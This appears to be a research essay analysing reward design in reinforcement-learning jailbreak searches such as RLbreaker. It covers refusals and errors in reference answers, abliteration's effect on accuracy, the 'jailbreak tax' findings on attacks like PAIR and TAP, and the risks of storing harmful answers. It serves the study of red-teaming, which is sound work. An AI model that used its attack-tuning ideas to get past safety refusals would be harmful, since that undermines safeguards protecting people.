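Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee an answer. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a model altered to stop refusing, which no longer refused any of the safe prompts in one test. But its attack success rate on a set of harmful requests rose only from 14.5% to 55.5%. Some of the remaining 44.5% may be poor answers rather than refusals, and neither would make a good reference.

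An invented example shows how many refusals a set of references can contain before the reward points the wrong way. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 against a sound reference and a refusal scores 0.6. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so an answer also scores about 0.6 against a reference that is a refusal. Let one refusal score 0.95 against another. If a share *f* of the references are refusals, answering earns

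0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.6*f* − 0.6(1 − *f*) − 0.95*f* = 0.2 − 0.55*f*

more than refusing does, on average.

| Share of references that are refusals | Average score of an answer | Average score of a refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.64 | +0.15 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.67 | +0.09 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.92 | −0.30 |

The reward favours answers over refusals until about 36% of the references are refusals, but it becomes much less informative before then. At 20%, the difference in reward between answers and refusals is less than half its original size, so the agent needs about five times as many attempts to detect it against the same random variation.

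RLbreaker's training episodes also end when the similarity between the target's response and the reference passes 0.7. If the reference is a refusal, the target's first refusal ends the episode as an apparent success, and the agent gets no further practice on that question.

### Refusals in the 2026 study

Mohammedalamen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their references may include refusals, which could inflate the success rates. A check for refusal phrases limits this inflation by rejecting any response that contains a listed phrase, but a refusal in unusual wording could still pass. A refusal used as a reference can also lower the success rate, since a real answer to that question would probably score below 0.7. With 20 questions, each reference can change the success rate by up to five percentage points, which is more than the dense reward's lead on either Llama model.

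The dense reward and the average similarity have no such check. If the study's appendix describes the dense reward correctly, the reward depends only on the highest similarity among all the questions, so a single reference that is itself a refusal could nearly disable it. Whenever the target refused that question, the highest similarity would be about 0.95, regardless of how the target responded to the other 19. If each reference had a 5% chance of being a refusal, the chance of at least one among 20 would be 64%.

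This problem doesn't seem to explain why the dense reward did worse on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya. It arises only when the target refuses, so it should have affected the Llama models more, yet the dense reward did better on them.

Researchers can easily find references that are themselves refusals by comparing each one with a standard refusal. In the study's one worked example, a flat refusal scored 0.35 against the reference, so the reference was evidently not a refusal. A score near 1 would have shown that it was, and the researchers could then have dropped the question or asked another model.

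### RLbreaker's fault test

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of refusals by replacing randomly chosen training references with a standard one-sentence refusal. They then retrained the agent against Llama-2-7b-chat and had GPT-4 judge the results as usual.

| References replaced | Average similarity | Judged success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 74.1% |
| 10% | 0.716 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 0.710 | 71.3% |

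They conclude that the agent can learn from the remaining questions. The invented example above is consistent with this, since the reward still favours answers at these levels.

The losses amount to about five and nine test questions. If the results are independent, the 2.8-point drop at 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 10. The test rules out a collapse but can't measure a moderate effect. The paper reports results for one target model, although the table's caption mentions two, and reports no repeated training runs.

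The caption also contradicts the text on what the percentages mean. According to the text, 10% and 20% of the references were unavailable, but the caption gives these as the shares still available. If the caption were right, an agent trained with refusals for 90% of its references would have done almost as well as the original, so similarity to an answer could hardly have contributed to its success. The text is more plausible, because success falls as the percentage rises.

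Random replacement is probably milder than what happens in practice. An unaligned model is likely to refuse the most extreme questions, which may have a lot in common. The agent receives the question as part of its input, so it could learn to prefer mutators that produce refusals on that kind of question. Chen and colleagues also didn't train an agent on only the remaining 80% or 90% of the questions, which would have shown whether bad references do more harm than missing ones.

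The test is presented as covering irrelevant references too, but it simulates only refusals. Wrong answers are harder to deal with, because a program can recognise most refusals, while finding an error requires someone who knows the right answer.

### A ceiling on knowledge

RLbreaker's references came from a model with about 7 billion parameters. The paper calls it an unaligned Vicuna-7b but cites a different model of that size, an uncensored WizardLM. Several of the target models were much larger and probably encoded more knowledge, but a response still earns the highest possible reward by matching the small model's answer, including its errors and style.

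*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun et al., 2025) shows how large such a knowledge gap can be. Unmodified, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.1% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.9%. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, they scored 69.5% and 79.2%. If the smaller model wrote the references for the maths problems, 17.9% of them would be wrong. On at least 11.8% of all the problems, the larger model would be right and the reference wrong.

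The encoder's insensitivity to single details may also protect correct responses from small errors in the reference. If the reference names the gardener as the culprit when the butler did it, a response that correctly names the butler would lose only a little similarity.

Ignorance does more damage when it makes the reference vague. If the unaligned model has never encountered the novel, it might write a general essay on crime fiction. The three-number encoder from the earlier example would give these scores:

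| Response | Similarity to a good reference | Similarity to a vague essay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to reveal the ending | 0.48 | 0 |
| Discusses other crime novels | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Reveals the ending | 0.96 | 0.80 |

With the essay as its reference, the agent still learns to avoid refusals, but it prefers empty answers to real ones. Chen and colleagues introduced reference answers to prevent this failure.

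The ceiling applies to the reward, but RLbreaker's results can exceed it. The agent only chooses mutators, so the target doesn't learn the reference model's mistakes, and GPT-4 can accept an answer that is better than the reference. In the 2026 study, the references also define success, so a better answer from a target with more knowledge than the unaligned model can be counted as a failure.

### What removing refusals costs in accuracy

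An unaligned model may also know less, or be less truthful, than the model it came from. Most of the recent evidence concerns abliteration, a technique that finds a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and removes it from the model's parameters. RLbreaker's reference model may have lost its refusals in another way, so this evidence is only a rough guide to it.

In the criminal-law paper, abliteration changed scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and instruction-following by at most one percentage point. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. The share of summaries that toned down their source fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, which is a benefit for anyone who wants complete answers.

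*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that the effect of abliteration on benchmark scores varies widely between models. On a shortened set of maths problems, one of four small models gained 1.2 points and another lost 9.2. All four scored lower on a shortened TruthfulQA, by 0.5 to 9.6 points, and the model with the largest drop there also lost the most in maths.

Abliteration can affect more than accuracy. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on decisions unrelated to refusal. The original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, yet abliteration made one model express less confidence and the other more. A reference answer from an abliterated model might therefore differ in tone from what the original model would have written, and a similarity reward could pass that difference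 on to the search.

The models mostly keep their general knowledge in these tests, so the size and age of the reference model probably matter more than whether its refusals were removed. The loss of truthfulness is still a concern, because a misconception stated fluently looks like a good reference to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

### Making and keeping harmful answers

RLbreaker has references for both its training and test questions, about 520 answers to harmful questions in total. A stored answer can be more dangerous than a jailbreak prompt because the information in it remains usable without any model, whereas a prompt loses most of its value once developers train the model to resist it.

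The safeguards in the RLbreaker paper concern the prompts, which Chen and colleagues share only for research and only with people who have confirmed academic email addresses. Their list of safeguards doesn't mention the reference answers, although anyone who wanted to reproduce the training exactly would need them. Other researchers could generate their own references, but those would differ from the originals and might change the results.

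Checking the references can distress the people who do it, because they have to read hundreds of answers about violence, abuse or weapons to find the refusals and errors. If nobody checks, those faults stay in the reward. An automatic filter for refusals reduces the reading but can't verify the facts.

Some content, most clearly sexual material involving children, is illegal to create or possess in many countries, and a research purpose may not be a defence. Researchers who generate references automatically from a list of questions need to first remove any that ask for such content, because deleting an answer later doesn't undo its creation.

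Researchers can avoid keeping most of the text, because the reward uses only the embedding of each reference. A program can calculate the embedding and then delete the answer. Researchers would then have to generate the answers again to correct a faulty reference or switch to another encoder. Deleting the answers also isn't perfectly secure, since an embedding can reveal some of the text it represents.

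### The marginal-harm argument

One defence of unaligned references is that a stored copy of the model's answers gives an attacker almost nothing new, since anyone can download an uncensored model and ask it the same questions. Nikolić and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and others for the related point that the same harmful capabilities may be available by other means, such as an internet search.

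This argument is fairly strong for unedited answers from a small public model. The search also produces harmful text whenever an attack succeeds, and that text comes from a target model that may contain more knowledge than the small one. Deleting the references would leave those responses in the logs.

The marginal-harm argument is strongest, however, when the references are poor. If the unaligned model lacks useful information about a question, its answer does little harm but is also a bad standard for judging the target. Researchers could improve the reference by using a more capable model or by having an expert correct it, but the corrected answer would contain information that the public model couldn't supply. Marking which answers are right makes even an unedited set more useful to an attacker. The marginal-harm argument for keeping a set of references therefore weakens as the set becomes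 more useful for training.

The argument also doesn't cover the risks to staff or the legal limits, which don't depend on whether someone else could have produced the same text.

### Rubrics and judges

Experts could write a rubric for each question instead of a full answer. For the detective novel, the rubric might give one point for naming the culprit, one for the motive and one for the clue that revealed the culprit. A judge would check each item, and the reward would be the share of points earned. This reward is dense, doesn't depend on the answer's style and is zero for an empty essay. It also isn't limited by a small model's knowledge, as long as the judge can apply the criteria.

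A rubric for a dangerous question may help an attacker more than a page of vague text from an unaligned model if it names the details that separate a working method from a useless one. Experts can write the criteria in general terms, for example by asking whether the response gives specific quantities, but a general rubric is worse at distinguishing right quantities from wrong ones. Experts also have to spend time on a rubric for every question.

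A judge that rates the response directly needs no reference answer. Such ratings have helped as an extra reward in other attacks, but their accuracy depends on what the judge knows. Nikolić and colleagues point out that even people need considerable expertise to assess harmful answers, and that it is unclear whether a language model has it. A judge without that expertise may reward confident mistakes, much as scoring against a weak reference does.

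### Harmless questions that a model refuses

*The Jailbreak Tax* avoids the need for experts by using questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, applied jailbreaks, and checked whether the models' answers were correct. They produced the refusals by instructing models not to discuss the subject, training them on examples of refusals, or rewording maths problems to sound harmful so that the models' existing safety training would take effect.

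| Model | Refusal rate with instructions | Refusal rate after training | Refusal rate for reworded problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 95.1% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 95.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested | Not tested | 92.8% |

These figures are for maths problems. The added refusals caused no significant loss of ability in checks on unrelated subjects, so the jailbreaks probably caused the wrong answers that followed them.

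Nikolić and colleagues measured how often each of eight attacks got an answer and how often those answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as

(*B* − *J*) / *B*,

where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak doesn't reduce accuracy, and a tax of 100% means that every answer is wrong.

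On the grade-school problems, PAIR had a tax of about 91% against Llama 3.1 70B, lowering the model's accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%. Telling the model to ignore its instruction to refuse did not reduce its accuracy, so overcoming a refusal doesn't inevitably cause such a loss. Retraining the model to answer and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples before the question, also preserved most of its accuracy.

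The tax showed no clear relation to attack success. An attack that gets answers to 99% of the grade-school problems but has a 91% tax produces correct answers to about 8% of them, while an attack that gets answers to 20% but has no tax produces correct answers to about 19%. A reward for avoiding refusals would score the first attack higher, although it is less useful.

Larger models didn't consistently lose less accuracy when jailbroken, and harder problems didn't consistently lead to larger losses. On the most difficult competition problems, PAIR still removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy. With the reworded problems, PAIR and TAP, a related attack, got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. That test is the most relevant to real safeguards because it relied on the model's own safety training.

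Training a model to refuse maths is an imperfect substitute for testing harmful questions, because such a model may be easier or harder to jailbreak than one trained to refuse dangerous requests. Maths also requires exact reasoning, which a distracting prompt may disrupt more than it disrupts the recall of facts. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models to measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks with checkable answers. Such a model could also write references without the knowledge gap, but it would be harder to argue that its answers are freely available.

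| Source of the reward | Harmful material it requires | Main limit on accuracy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from an unaligned model | A full answer to each question | The model's refusals, errors and vagueness | One answer per question |
| Expert rubric | Criteria, which may be sensitive | The judge's ability to apply them | Expert time and a judge call per response |
| Judge rating | None | The judge's own knowledge | A judge call per response |
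| Harmless questions with known answers | None | Differences between artificial and real refusals | Making a model refuse the subject |

Harmless questions are the best choice for studying rewards, although they can't show whether a particular model will reveal dangerous information. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) has already reused the maths design to measure separately whether a model answers and whether the answer is correct. A search could make the same distinction with a reward of 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one.

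Researchers could also use the design to run the test missing from the RLbreaker paper. They would replace 10% or 20% of the correct reference solutions with wrong ones and measure how many correct answers the trained agent obtains. The refusal rate depends on how they make the model refuse, so they could repeat the test both when successes are common and when they are rare.
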